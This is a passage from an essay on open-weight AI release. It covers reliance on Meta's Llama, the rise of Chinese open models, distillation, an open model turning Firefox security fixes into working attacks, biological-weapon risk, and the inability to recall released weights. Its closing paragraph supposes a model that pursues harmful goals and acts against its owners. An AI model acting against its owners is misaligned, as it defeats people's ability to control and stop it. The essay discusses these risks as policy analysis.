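This exposes a weakness in the argument that open release prevents a few companies from controlling AI. People who had built products on Llama could keep their copies forever, but they depended on Meta for a better model, which it could decide not to release. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Frontier models now cost far more to train, so very few organizations can replace a company that stops releasing them. Kapoor and colleagues also expected open models to do little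 about concentration among suppliers of chips and computing power.

LeCun had told senators that sharing models openly would keep the United States ahead and ensure that the models everyone built on reflected American values. By 2026, however, the best open models came from Z.ai, Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories, while the leading American laboratories kept their best models closed.

Western companies still release open models. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, as an open model with some restrictions on its use. Amazon and Mistral, a French company whose co-founder Arthur Mensch had signed the Mozilla statement, released new open weights late in the year.

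Open models have also become a political cause in Washington. In July, Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition," according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Ng made much the same accusation in his letter about Hugging Face. A ban on American open models would not remove the Chinese ones, which anyone can already download. That is a good practical argument against a ban, but it does not make new releases safer.

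### When open models reach abilities that laboratories withhold

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had measured, and Anthropic restricted who could use it. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that by June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, was warning that open models might soon have similar abilities. At a lag of four to seven months, such a model would arrive between August and November. The institute cautioned that its measurements could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

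There is some reason to expect a longer delay. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* pointed to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials have accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so the outputs a rival could copy would mostly lack those skills. If this explanation is correct, withholding an ability from the public also slows its spread to open models. A determined laboratory can still train hacking skills through reinforcement learning, which suits the task because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

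An experiment with Mozilla's Firefox browser suggests what may happen next. Mozilla, which organized the 2023 statement, develops Firefox in public, so an attacker can read a security fix and try to exploit the flaw before the corrected version reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

This casts doubt on the assumptions behind the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. Defenders still have better models, but these don't help much if fixes take weeks to reach people. Mozilla could solve this by delivering updates faster or delaying publication of the fixes, but a small hospital with old software and no security staff may not be able to respond as quickly.

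LeCun's argument can therefore hold for hacking if defenders get the new abilities first and have time to use them. That favors releasing powerful weights after a delay instead of immediately, and it requires closed laboratories to let defenders use the abilities they withhold from the public. At Hugging Face, defenders could not use those abilities through the closed models.

The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. Six months is enough to fix a lot of software, but not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine for a new disease. LeCun's point that good people outnumber bad ones does not help much when, as Bengio argued, one attacker can release a disease that everybody else has to stop. Testing like OpenAI's and strict filtering of training data would matter more here than the number of people who can inspect the model.

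The risk of losing control raises a problem that the marginal risk test leaves out. If a capable model turned out to pursue harmful goals, people would want to stop every copy. A government order made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but no order could remove GLM-5.2 from the computers that already have it. Businesses that worry about losing access see this as an advantage, and for today's open models they may be right. But if an open model could act against its owners, stopping it would depend on every owner noticing the danger and switching off their copy.
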